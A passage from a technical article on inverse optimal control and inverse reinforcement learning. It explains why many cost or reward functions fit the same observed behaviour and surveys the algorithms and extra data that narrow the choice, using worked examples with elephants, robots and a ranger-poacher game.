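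Lagrangian mechanics has the same freedom. The action of a path is the total over time of a function called the Lagrangian, which for a particle of mass 1 is ½|v|² − U. A real path makes the action stationary, meaning that small changes to the path barely alter it. Adding the rate of change of a function of position and time to the Lagrangian does not change the equations of motion, because physicists compare only paths with the same two endpoints. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) draws the parallel with control theory, where maximising a reward amounts to minimising an action. But a planner usually has a fixed start and a free end, so the end term needs the extra conditions above.

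Rouot and Lasserre give an example of how different the candidate costs can be. An agent inside a circle of radius 1 must reach the edge, moving at a speed of at most 1. Its cost per unit of time is |x|ᵖ, where |x| is its distance from the centre. If p = 0, the total cost is just the time it takes to reach the edge. If p = 2, the cost per unit of time is almost zero near the centre and rises to 1 at the edge. For every p, the best plan is to move straight outwards at full speed, so p cannot be inferred from the track.

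Limits on what an agent can do also make its costs harder to infer. Pauwels and colleagues consider an agent moving along a line at speed u, again with a top speed of 1, that incurs a cost of 1 + ½αu² per unit of time until it reaches a target. If it travels at half its top speed, α must be 8. If it travels at top speed, any α from 0 to 2 fits, because the agent might have preferred to go faster.

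### Kalman's question

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy a year before Kalman's article appeared, and solved some simple cases. Kalman's linear-quadratic version allows sharper answers. Give the elephant some friction, so that ẍ = −kx − βẋ, and look for a cost of the form

q₁x² + q₂v² + a²

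that makes this the best choice of acceleration without discounting. Solving the HJB equation gives q₁ = k² and q₂ = β² − 2k.

The standard problem doesn't allow negative state costs, so this elephant's motion is optimal only if β² ≥ 2k. With less friction, q₂ is negative and the cost has to reward speed. With no friction, the cost is twice the one from the least cost principle with γ = 0. The elephant overshoots the water whenever β² < 4k. Overshooting doesn't prove bad planning, because when 2k ≤ β² < 4k the elephant overshoots while following the best plan for a cost that the standard problem allows.

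The question becomes trivial if the cost can also contain products of the state and the control. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear feedback law is then optimal for some quadratic cost. One such cost is (a + kx + βv)², which is zero only when the elephant follows its usual law, a = −kx − βv. Pauwels and colleagues describe the same construction for nonlinear systems. Such a cost fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates it, like the reward for following the usual route in the corridor.

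Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, found the necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to share an optimal feedback law when the dynamics are fixed. Two costs that differ only by a positive factor always meet these conditions. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study linear systems with a deadline, where the best response to a given state changes as the deadline approaches. If the observer already knows the costs of the states, including the cost of the final state, the response over the whole period determines the costs of the controls. The exception is when some fixed combination of the controls always stays at zero, because the agent's behavior then reveals little about what using that combination would cost.

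### Different costs with the same shortest paths

Geometers have studied a version of this problem since the 19th century. A metric assigns a length to every short step, and an observer can model the agent as minimizing the total length of its path. The agent then follows geodesics, which are the shortest paths at least over short distances. If two metrics have the same geodesics, the observer can't tell from the routes alone which one the agent is using.

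Jean, Maslovskaya and Zelenko (2018), in *On Projective and Affine Equivalence of Sub-Riemannian Metrics*, took up the problem because researchers use inverse optimal control to study human movement. In their example, a sphere rests on a plane. Projecting the sphere onto the plane from its centre turns great circles, the shortest routes on the sphere, into straight lines. An agent that walks in straight lines on the plane might therefore be minimising either ordinary distance or distance on the sphere. If the sphere has radius 1, a small step outwards at a distance of 1 from the point of contact is half as long on the sphere as on the plane. Timing would distinguish the two, since an agent that covers equal spherical distances in equal times would walk outwards twice as fast there as at the point of contact.

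Timing doesn't always help an observer tell two metrics apart. Suppose two elephants walk on a flat plain. A short step takes one of them dx² + dy² of effort and the other dx² + 4dy², so moving north–south is harder for the second. Both walk from place to place in a straight line at constant speed. The observer can't detect the difference because the effort is a sum of two independent parts, one for each direction, and changing their weights doesn't change the best paths. Eisenhart proved in 1923 that two metrics that aren't proportional can share geodesics and timing only if the space splits locally in this way. Levi-Civita had already classified, in 1896, metrics that share only the shapes of their geodesics. Most metrics have no non-proportional counterpart of either kind.

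These theorems assume that the agent can move in any direction. A wheeled robot can drive and turn but can't slide sideways, although it can reach a spot beside it by combining the two. Sinkule and Zelenko, in *Levi-Civita's Type Theorem for Projectively Equivalent Sub-Riemannian Metrics on Step 2 Distributions* (October 2026), extended both theorems to "step 2" systems. In these systems, the allowed movements and the new directions gained by combining them in pairs are enough to reach every nearby position. If two non-proportional costs give the same geodesics with the same timing, the system again splits into independent parts. For example, if one planner steers two robots in an open yard, their best paths don't show whether the planner counts the first robot's movements more heavily than the second's.

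A single robot with two controls can't be split like this. Jean and colleagues proved that for such a robot, any other metric whose geodesics have the same shapes must be the original multiplied by a factor that may vary from place to place. Sinkule and Zelenko proved that in step 2 systems, a factor that preserves the geodesics must be constant. Together, these results mean the shapes of all the robot's geodesics determine its cost function up to scale, even without timing. Zelenko had already classified the simplest step 2 systems, including this robot, in 2004.

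This uniqueness holds only if the observer knows that the cost is a metric. Jean and colleagues note that in the plane, straight lines are also the lowest-cost paths for a much larger class of costs. Hamel described that class when he solved the two-dimensional version of Hilbert's fourth problem.

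## Which rewards fit the same behaviour, and what further data separates them

In a Markov decision process, short formulas describe every reward that fits a given policy. Infinitely many rewards always fit, but far fewer fit an agent that sometimes makes mistakes than one that never does.

### Agents that always choose the best action

In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal when the reward r(s) depends only on the state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when

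(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

in every state and for every action a. Here (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r lists the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The condition therefore means that no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. The all-zero reward always meets it, because the left side is then zero.

In the corridor from A to the water at C, with γ = 0.9, the condition reduces to two inequalities:

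r(B) ≤ r(C) and r(A) ≤ 0.1r(B) + 0.9r(C).

The true reward, (0, 0, 1) for the three cells, satisfies both. So does (0, 0.9, 1), which makes B almost as good as the water, and so does (0.4, −4, 1), which makes B a place the elephant hates but has to cross. The rewards differ only in how they rank plans the elephant does not follow. If B is pleasant, walking from A to B and staying there is worth 8.1, and staying in A is worth 0. If B is unpleasant, these plans are worth −35.6 and 4 respectively.

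More candidates fit if the reward can depend on actions, such as the earlier reward of 1 for each action on the elephant's usual route. Cao and colleagues suggest that the amount can be any positive number in each state, but the reward can fail to fit the behaviour if the amounts differ. If walking from B to C gave a reward of 100 and staying in C gave 1, the elephant would keep going back to B to get the 100 again.

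An observer can rule out the all-zero reward by assuming that the agent sometimes takes each of its best actions, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) do in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Any action the agent never takes must then be strictly worse. The inequalities for the corridor therefore become strict, but infinitely many rewards still satisfy them.

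### Why shaping potentials cancel

Suppose an observer adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where h is a shaping potential. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted additions come to

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + … = γⁿh(sₙ) − h(s₀).

Every state in between appears twice, with opposite signs, so its terms cancel. As in continuous time, the end term γⁿh(sₙ) shrinks to zero on a long path, leaving only −h(s₀), which is the same for every plan that starts in s₀. This is why Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 result holds for any transition probabilities.

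Shaping can change what a reward appears to be about. If h is the value function of the corridor (8.1 in A, 9 in B and 10 at the water), every step on the elephant's usual route has a shaped reward of 0, including staying at the water. The shaped reward is −0.81 for staying in A, −0.9 for staying in B and −1.71 for walking back from B to A. An observer given this reward might conclude that the elephant just dislikes leaving its route.

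### Agents that choose with some randomness

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward, because it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the actions. Such an agent is said to be entropy-regularised, and a larger λ makes it more random. Its best policy is

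π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ), with Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[v(s′)],

where f is the reward, v is the value function (now including the entropy terms) and E is the average over possible next states. The probabilities add up to 1 only if

v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

with the sum running over the actions. Taking the logarithm of the policy gives the reward:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

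The observer knows the policy but not v. Cao and colleagues proved that v can be any function of the state, and that each choice of v gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy.

To see why, we can pick any v and define f by the last formula. Then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the equation for v gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the value function's equation.

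No other function V solves it. If one did, the scaled difference g = (V − v)/λ would satisfy

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

The right side is an average, so it cannot exceed exp(γ max g). In the state where g is largest, this gives max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ is below 1, max g ≤ 0. The same argument in the state where g is smallest gives min g ≥ 0. So g is zero everywhere, v is the agent's value function, and the agent's policy is the observed one.

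Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. The observer also has to know λ, since doubling both λ and f leaves the policy unchanged.

For example, suppose an elephant moves between a west pool and an east pool. Each day it stays or moves with equal probability, γ is 0.9 and λ is 1. If v is zero at both pools, all four rewards are log ½ = −0.693, and the elephant has no preference. If v is 0 at the west pool and 1 at the east pool, the formula gives a very different reward:

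| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| West pool | −0.693 | −1.593 |
| East pool | −0.593 | 0.307 |

This elephant's immediate reward is 0.9 lower for moving east than for staying in the west, and 0.9 higher for moving west than for staying in the east. It still acts at random, because being at the east pool tomorrow is worth 0.9 more today than being at the west pool, which exactly cancels the difference. The flat reward and this uneven one fit its behaviour equally well, however long the observer watches.

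Cao and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Starting from six random guesses, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. They gave the program the exact policy and transition probabilities, so sampling error did not cause the mismatch.

### Which differences matter in a new setting

Skalse and colleagues allow the reward r(s,a,s′) to depend on the next state as well, which adds another ambiguity that they call S′-redistribution. The observer can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another, as long as the average for each action stays the same. The table shows which changes to the reward do not change behaviour, assuming the observer knows how noisy the agent is.

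| Change to the reward | Agent takes only best actions | Agent chooses with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | no trace | no trace |
| Redistribution between next states | no trace | no trace |
| New rewards for moves the agent can never reach | no trace | no trace |
| Multiplication by a positive number | no trace | changes behaviour |
| Other changes that keep the same best actions | no trace | usually changes behaviour |

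Changing the rewards can change the best actions even if the rewards stay in the same order. With γ = 0.9, an agent prefers a reward of 2.4 one step from now to a reward of 2 now. If the observer replaces each reward with its square root, the agent prefers the immediate reward.

An optimal agent also reveals little about the rewards in places it avoids. An elephant that starts in B and walks to the water never enters A, so the reward in A could be any number below 1.

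The column for noisy agents covers both the entropy-regularised agent and the "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which chooses noisily now but values the future as if it would make no more mistakes. For both, Skalse and Abate show that the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the original setting, because all the candidate rewards rank every policy in the same order. For perfectly optimal agents, the candidate rewards have the same best policies but can rank the others differently, as the corridor rewards did.

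Redistribution can ruin predictions in a new setting. Suppose an elephant that tries to wade across a river succeeds 90% of the time, and the true reward is 0 whether it succeeds or fails. A reward of c for succeeding and −9c for failing also averages 0, so it fits the same behaviour. If the success rate drops to 89%, the average becomes −0.1c. Because c can be any number, positive or negative, the candidate rewards make very different predictions after a small change in the river.

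Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a candidate's expected rewards can take any values. Skalse and Abate express the result as a distance between rewards, which ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. After any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, some candidates are at distance 1 from each other. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

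An observer can remove redistribution by assuming that the reward does not depend on the next state, but shaping can then also lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose the corridor has the shaped reward, and the farmer's fence between B and C and the new path from A are back. If the reward depends on where each move ends, pushing against the fence leaves the elephant in B with a reward of −0.9 a step, or −9 in total. Turning back and taking the new path gives −0.9 in total, which is better by 8.1, exactly as under the original reward. If the observer has attached the reward to the action alone, walking towards C still gives a reward of 0 when the fence blocks the way, so the model predicts that the elephant will push against the fence for ever.

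### Two levels of patience

An agent's policy depends on both its immediate reward and the future reward it expects. Observing agents with the same reward function but different discount factors can separate the two.

Suppose a second elephant at the pools has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the flat reward, it still chooses at random. Under the uneven reward, being at the east pool tomorrow adds only 0.5 to the appeal of moving east, which no longer offsets the loss of 0.9. It therefore stays in the west with probability 0.599 and leaves the east with the same probability.

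An observer who sees these probabilities can work backwards. Let D₁ be how much more the east pool is worth than the west pool to the patient elephant, and D₂ the same for the impatient one. Both elephants must have the same difference in reward between staying and moving at the west pool, so

0.9D₁ = 0.4 + 0.5D₂,

where 0.4 is log(0.599/0.401). They must also have the same difference in reward between staying in the west and staying in the east, so

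−0.1D₁ = 0.4 − 0.5D₂.

The only solution is D₁ = D₂ = 1, which gives the uneven reward up to a constant. No amount of behavioural data can determine the constant, because adding the same number to every reward never changes a policy.

This doesn't work in every environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) found the exact condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two discount factors determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the expected next value of every non-constant function of the state depends on the action. In other words, the agent must be able to influence every aspect of its situation.

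A short argument shows why the condition is enough. Suppose two rewards fit both agents, and let w₁ and w₂ be the differences they imply in the value functions of the patient and the impatient agent. Both agents must imply the same difference in reward, so

w₁(s) − γ₁E[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E[w₂(s′)]

for every action. Rearranging gives w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[γ₁w₁(s′) − γ₂w₂(s′)]. The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side can't either. Under the condition, γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must then be a constant. This makes w₁ − w₂ a constant too, and since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, both w₁ and w₂ are constants. The two rewards therefore differ only by a constant.

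When Cao and colleagues gave their program the policies for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before. Such data are hard to find outside simulations, because the observer needs two agents with the same reward and has to know each agent's discount factor.

### Two environments, or several experts

A change of environment is easier to find. Rolland and colleagues point out that it can even come from observing one agent before and after its surroundings change, provided that the agent adapts and its reward stays the same. The dry season, for example, changes where an elephant can drink, but it may also make the elephant thirstier, which changes the reward if the model's states don't include thirst.

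If both environments share the reward f, the formula for f must give the same answer in each. This produces one linear equation for every state and action, with the two value functions as unknowns. Rolland and colleagues showed that the equations determine f up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank is one less than the number of unknowns because the constant remains undetermined. If no f satisfies the equations, either the two agents do not share a reward or they do not choose in the way the model assumes.

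Suppose mud at the pools makes a fraction p of the elephant's moves fail, leaving it where it was. Comparing its behaviour with and without mud determines the reward for any p above zero. But the calculation divides by γp, so if only one move in a hundred fails, errors in the estimated policy are magnified about a hundredfold or more. Cao and colleagues warn that identification in practice depends on how sensitive the equations are to such errors.

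Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make a matrix's rank appear higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues show that the observer can trust the result if the estimated transition matrices are within ε of the true ones and the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is above ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions.

In simulations, the rank was high enough for all 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It was also high enough for a grid of 100 cells in which the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

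However, Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, a model could give the elephant a bonus on every rainy day. Since the elephant cannot make it rain, the bonus would not affect any decision, so we can't tell from its tracks whether it enjoys the rain. The force models have the same limitation, because adding a function of time alone to φ leaves the motion unchanged.

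Such gaps do not always prevent prediction. The candidate rewards predict behaviour correctly in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would not rule out any more of them. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. Observing four experts, each under a different wind pattern, did not identify the full reward, but it determined enough of the reward to give the best policy under a new pattern, and observing further experts added nothing.

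The same reasoning applies to discount factors. Observing an agent's behaviour under two discount factors is enough to predict its behaviour under any third if some action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions. Staying put is such an action if nothing else changes while the agent stays, because its matrix is then the identity, which commutes with every matrix.

Restricting the form of the reward can also make it identifiable. In a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly, the matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 required for identification. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment made it possible to recover the weights exactly.

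The scale of a perfectly optimal agent's reward cannot be identified from its behaviour, however many environments it is observed in. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin, Singh and Jiang showing that an observer who can choose the environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to an additive constant and a positive factor.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer who sees one agent in one environment can still make progress by assuming that its reward depends only on where it is. The formula for f must then give the same answer for every action in a state. With one action a₀ as the reference, this requires

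λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ(E[v(s′)|a] − E[v(s′)|a₀])

for every state and action. These equations may have no solution, so the observer can test the assumption. At the pools, they require the elephant to leave the west pool exactly as often as it stays at the east pool. If it leaves both pools 60% of the time, no reward for the pools alone explains its behaviour. If it leaves the west pool 60% of the time and stays at the east pool 60% of the time, the east pool must have the higher reward, by 0.45. If it chooses at random, both pools must have the same reward. This excludes the uneven reward, although only by assumption.

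When the equations do have a solution, the reward is unique up to a constant under the same condition that applies to two discount factors. For moves that always succeed, Cao and colleagues state this condition in terms of links between states, correcting an earlier version by Fu, Luo and Levine. Two states are linked if the agent can reach each of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The observer can identify the reward if and only if every pair of states is linked.

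This fails for an animal that has to alternate. Suppose an elephant spends every day at one of two pastures and every night at one of two waterholes. It can choose either pasture each morning and either waterhole each evening, but it never chooses between a pasture and a waterhole. If the observer adds 1 to the reward of each pasture and subtracts 1/γ from the reward of each waterhole, the discounted loss at each waterhole cancels the gain at the pasture before it, so the elephant's best choices stay the same. The observer can therefore learn which pasture and which waterhole the elephant prefers, but not whether it prefers grass or water.

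### Behaviour before a deadline

A deadline can also separate present rewards from future ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this in 2021 for moves with certain outcomes, and Cao and colleagues extended it to moves with random outcomes. This works only if the observer knows when the task ends and what each final state is worth, and the reward stays the same over time.

On the last step, the agent weighs the reward of each action only against known final payoffs, so an observer can infer from its choices how the rewards of different actions compare within each state. The observer can then use its behaviour on earlier steps to compare the states with each other. In the corridor, an elephant that starts in A needs only three steps before the deadline. The observer has to watch many such runs, because each has only one last step. This method also fails for the elephant that alternates between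 pastures and waterholes.

### What economists assume instead

Economists reached similar conclusions earlier using dynamic discrete choice models, in which each action has an extra random payoff that only the agent sees. With the usual distribution for these payoffs, the agent behaves just like the entropy-regularised one. Rust pointed out in 1994 that observed choices do not determine both the reward and the discount factor. This follows from the theorem of Cao and colleagues, because the formula gives a reward that fits the policy for every γ.

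Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 what an economist has to add. If the discount factor, the distribution of the random payoffs and the reward r₀(s) of one action in every state are known, the choices determine all the other rewards. Fixing r₀ supplies the n missing numbers, because v then has to satisfy

v(s) = r₀(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[v(s′)|a₀],

which has exactly one solution.

Economists often set r₀ to zero for convenience, and this can lead to wrong predictions. If the observer assumes that staying earns 0 at both pools, the choices imply that moving earns 0 too. If the true reward is the uneven one, the observer will wrongly predict that a less patient elephant also chooses at random.

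Magnac and Thesmar estimate the discount factor by comparing situations that give the agent the same reward now but different prospects later. If an elephant learns that a pool will dry up next week and doesn't change its behaviour, it probably gives next week little weight.

When the agent is a person who can answer questions, comparisons are another way to find the missing numbers. Suppose people choose between two short sequences of steps, with noise that depends on the difference in total reward. Skalse and colleagues show that these choices determine the reward of every possible step, with no shaping left over, because the sequences can end in different places and the term γⁿh(sₙ) no longer vanishes. If someone prefers a certain step to doing nothing 73% of the time, and the noise has a scale of 1, the step has a reward of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. This inference depends heavily on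 the exact form of the noise. Noiseless answers would reveal less, since they show only which sequence is better, not by how much.

### Continuous spaces and games

Most of these theorems assume a finite number of states, but GPS tracks record movement through continuous space. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the main result to continuous states and actions for entropy-regularised agents with a fixed deadline. Two rewards produce the same distribution of tracks if and only if they differ by shaping, ignoring differences that the agent has zero probability of encountering. For example, changing the reward at a single point on a plain usually has no effect, because the probability of landing exactly on that point is zero. The reward and the shaping potential can both change with time here, so a deadline alone does not remove the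 ambiguity.

A reward can also be modelled as a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to water and tree cover. The agent's behaviour may leave some combinations of the weights undetermined, and these combinations are the same whatever the true weights are. An observer who knows the transition probabilities can therefore work out in advance which combinations the agent's tracks will never determine.

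Another agent's behaviour can also make different rewards fit the same data. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, such as a ranger and a poacher. Suppose the ranger patrols the north and south of a park equally often, and the poacher also goes to each half equally often. The poacher may be trying to avoid the ranger, with a reward of 1 for going to the other half and −1 for going to the same half, so that both halves have an average reward of 0. Or the poacher may not care where the ranger is. If the ranger switches to patrolling only the north, a poacher who wants to avoid the ranger goes south 88% of the time (at a noise scale of 1), while an indifferent poacher still goes south half the time.

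Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games no single leader strategy is informative enough, even with unlimited observations. They therefore have the leader vary its strategy, choosing each one partly for what the follower's response will reveal. After K rounds, the leader's expected loss from not knowing the follower's reward is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of unknown weights in that reward. In the hardest games, no method can achieve a loss below order √(d/K), so halving the loss takes four times as many rounds.

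## How inverse reinforcement learning algorithms choose one reward

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm has to return one reward even when many fit the same behaviour. If an agent walks from A to B, it may like B or dislike A, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay note in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They add that researchers have no agreed way to choose between the rewards that fit. Each algorithm has its own rule for choosing, and the reward it returns can depend on that rule as much as on the data.

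### Largest margins and matched features

Ng and Russell's linear programme of 2000 looks for the reward that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin. In each state it measures how much better the observed action is than the next-best one. It then maximises the sum of these margins minus a penalty on large rewards:

Σₛ minₐ [(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r](s) − w Σₛ |r(s)|.

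The minimum runs over the actions the agent did not take, and w is the weight of the penalty. The observer also limits the size of each reward. Without that limit, doubling the reward would always improve the score when w is small.

In the corridor with water at C, and with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the score works out at 2.9r(C) − 1.9r(B) − r(A) minus the penalty. The programme's answer depends on w:

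| Penalty weight w | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.9 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.9 to 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ng and Russell suggested choosing a w just below the point where the inferred reward becomes zero everywhere. In the corridor this gives the true reward, but only because the true reward is zero in most places. An elephant that hated B would walk the same route, and the programme would still assign B a reward of zero.

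Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ·f(s). An imitator whose discounted feature counts match the expert's therefore earns the same total reward, whatever the weights θ are. The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is close to zero.

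An imitator can match an agent's feature counts and still behave differently. Suppose an elephant divides each day between water and shade, with discounted counts of 7 and 3. An imitator would have the same average counts if it spent all its time at the water with probability 0.7 and all its time in the shade otherwise. The reward weights from the last round are only a by-product of the search for matching counts.

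### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues proposed a different tie-break in 2008. Among all the distributions over tracks that match the observed feature counts, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond the match. If moves always succeed, this distribution is

P(τ|θ) = exp(θ·f(τ))/Z(θ),

where f(τ) is the total of the features along track τ and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all possible tracks. The average log-likelihood of n observed tracks, and its gradient, are

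L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ θ·f(τᵢ) − log Z(θ),

∇L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(τᵢ) − Σ_τ P(τ|θ) f(τ).

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the predicted ones. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, predicts the counts, raises the weight of any feature that the agent meets more often than predicted, and repeats. Suppose an elephant at a fork takes the path to a pool 80% of the time, and the only feature is 1 on that path and 0 on the other. With the feature's weight θ at 0, the predicted share is 50%, so the gradient is 0.3 and θ rises. θ settles at log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the elephant had taken that path every time, the gradient would stay positive and θ would grow without limit.

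Maximum entropy determines how random the agent is assumed to be, while the reward that the algorithm returns depends on the features. If every action in every state has its own feature, all the rewards that differ only by shaping have the same likelihood, so the result depends on where the search started, as it did in Cao and colleagues' program.

Cao and colleagues also remark that the simple trajectory form treats the agent as short-sighted. This is true if the observer splits exp(θ·f(τ)) into one factor per step and normalises each separately, because the probability of an action then depends only on its immediate reward, as if γ were 0. When moves always succeed and Z sums over whole trajectories, an action's probability also depends on the rewards that follow it.

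Maximizing the entropy of the distribution over tracks causes another problem when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an elephant can take a path with one outcome or a ford with two equally likely outcomes, and is indifferent among all three. The highest-entropy distribution has it choose the ford two thirds of the time, because two of the three possible tracks cross it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the usual remedy is causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. With causal entropy, the elephant chooses the ford half the time.

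The causal version maximises this entropy subject to matching the expert's feature counts. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty for violating it, and these multipliers are the reward weights. In each round, the algorithm must solve a planning problem to find the best policy under the current weights, then take one gradient step on the weights.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared two ways of fitting such a model. One maximises the likelihood of the agent's actions. The other, min-max IRL, looks for the reward under which the observed tracks fall least short of the best achievable total, including the entropy bonus. With unlimited data the two give the same answer. With a limited number of tracks they also agree if each action has a certain outcome. If outcomes are random, the two objectives differ by a term for luck, which is the value of the state the agent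 reached minus the average value it could expect. The likelihood can then have several peaks, and a search could get stuck on one that isn't the highest. The min-max problem is convex, so any minimum is global.

They also proved a faster learning rate for min-max IRL with a fixed deadline and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted tracks exceeds the lowest value the features allow by an amount that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of tracks. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many tracks now cuts the bound on the excess by a factor of a hundred instead of ten. The squared error in the weights also shrinks as 1/n, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors when the model is correct and the outcomes of moves are certain. But this measure of error gives no weight to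 combinations of features that leave behaviour unchanged, so faster learning doesn't help choose among rewards that differ only in those combinations.

### Priors over rewards

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability distribution over rewards:

P(r|tracks) ∝ P(tracks|r) P(r).

When two rewards produce the same policy, the prior P(r) alone sets their relative odds. Every track is equally likely under both, so observing more tracks doesn't change those odds. An observer who starts out thinking the flat reward at the two pools is three times as likely as the uneven one will still think so after watching the elephant for its whole life. Unlike a single estimate, the result shows the remaining doubt. But the method takes more computation, and Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had made it work only in fairly simple environments, such as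 small ones with discrete states. Wu, Zhao and Wu's more recent *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes learning a distribution over rewards together with the full distribution of the totals they produce, from recorded data alone.

Levine, Popović and Koltun showed in 2011 that a Gaussian process can serve as the prior. Places with similar features then get similar rewards, and the reward need not be a weighted sum of the features. For example, it could rise as an elephant nears water and fall again at the edge, where lions wait. The kernel determines which of the rewards that fit the trajectories is selected. It alone determines the reward for combinations of features that the agent never met, as it does for unvisited ground in the force models.

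### Training against a classifier

Adversarial IRL, from Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), breaks the tie by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. It trains an imitator and a classifier together. The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the real agent and not from the imitator:

D = exp(F)/(exp(F) + π(a|s)), with F = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the imitator's policy, g is the candidate reward and h is a shaping potential. In each round, the imitator produces new trajectories and the classifier adjusts g and h to distinguish them from the real ones. The imitator is then trained to maximize F − log π, which is higher for moves that look real to the classifier.

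When the classifier can do no better than chance, D is ½ everywhere and F equals log π(a|s). For an entropy-regularised agent with a noise scale of 1 and deterministic transitions, log π(a|s) also equals the reward plus γv(s′) − v(s). Setting g to the reward and h to the value function v is therefore one solution. Whether there are others depends on the conditions for identifying state-only rewards.

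The argument fails if outcomes are random. An elephant's probability of trying a ford can't depend on whether the crossing later succeeds, but F does depend on it whenever the two outcomes have different values of h. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial methods do worse in such environments, and builds an estimate of the transition probabilities into the shaping term. Neither version works if the state-only assumption is false. If an elephant dislikes the effort of climbing, a reward that depends only on place can account for this only by giving the hilltop a lower value.

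### Fixing a normalisation

A more open way to break the tie is to state an extra condition and solve for the one reward that meets it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this for entropy-regularised agents. The observer chooses a reference policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and requires the average reward under μ to equal g:

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

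If μ always takes the same action, this is the economists' assumption that one action has a known reward. If μ gives every action the same probability and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero. In medicine, μ could be standard care and g its average recorded outcome.

With a noise scale of 1, the rewards that fit the observed policy differ only in the value function c:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

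Substituting this into the normalisation gives

c(s) = g(s) − Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σₐ μ(a|s) E[c(s′)|s,a].

This is Bellman's equation for a fixed policy. It contains no maximum, so it is linear, and it has exactly one bounded solution.

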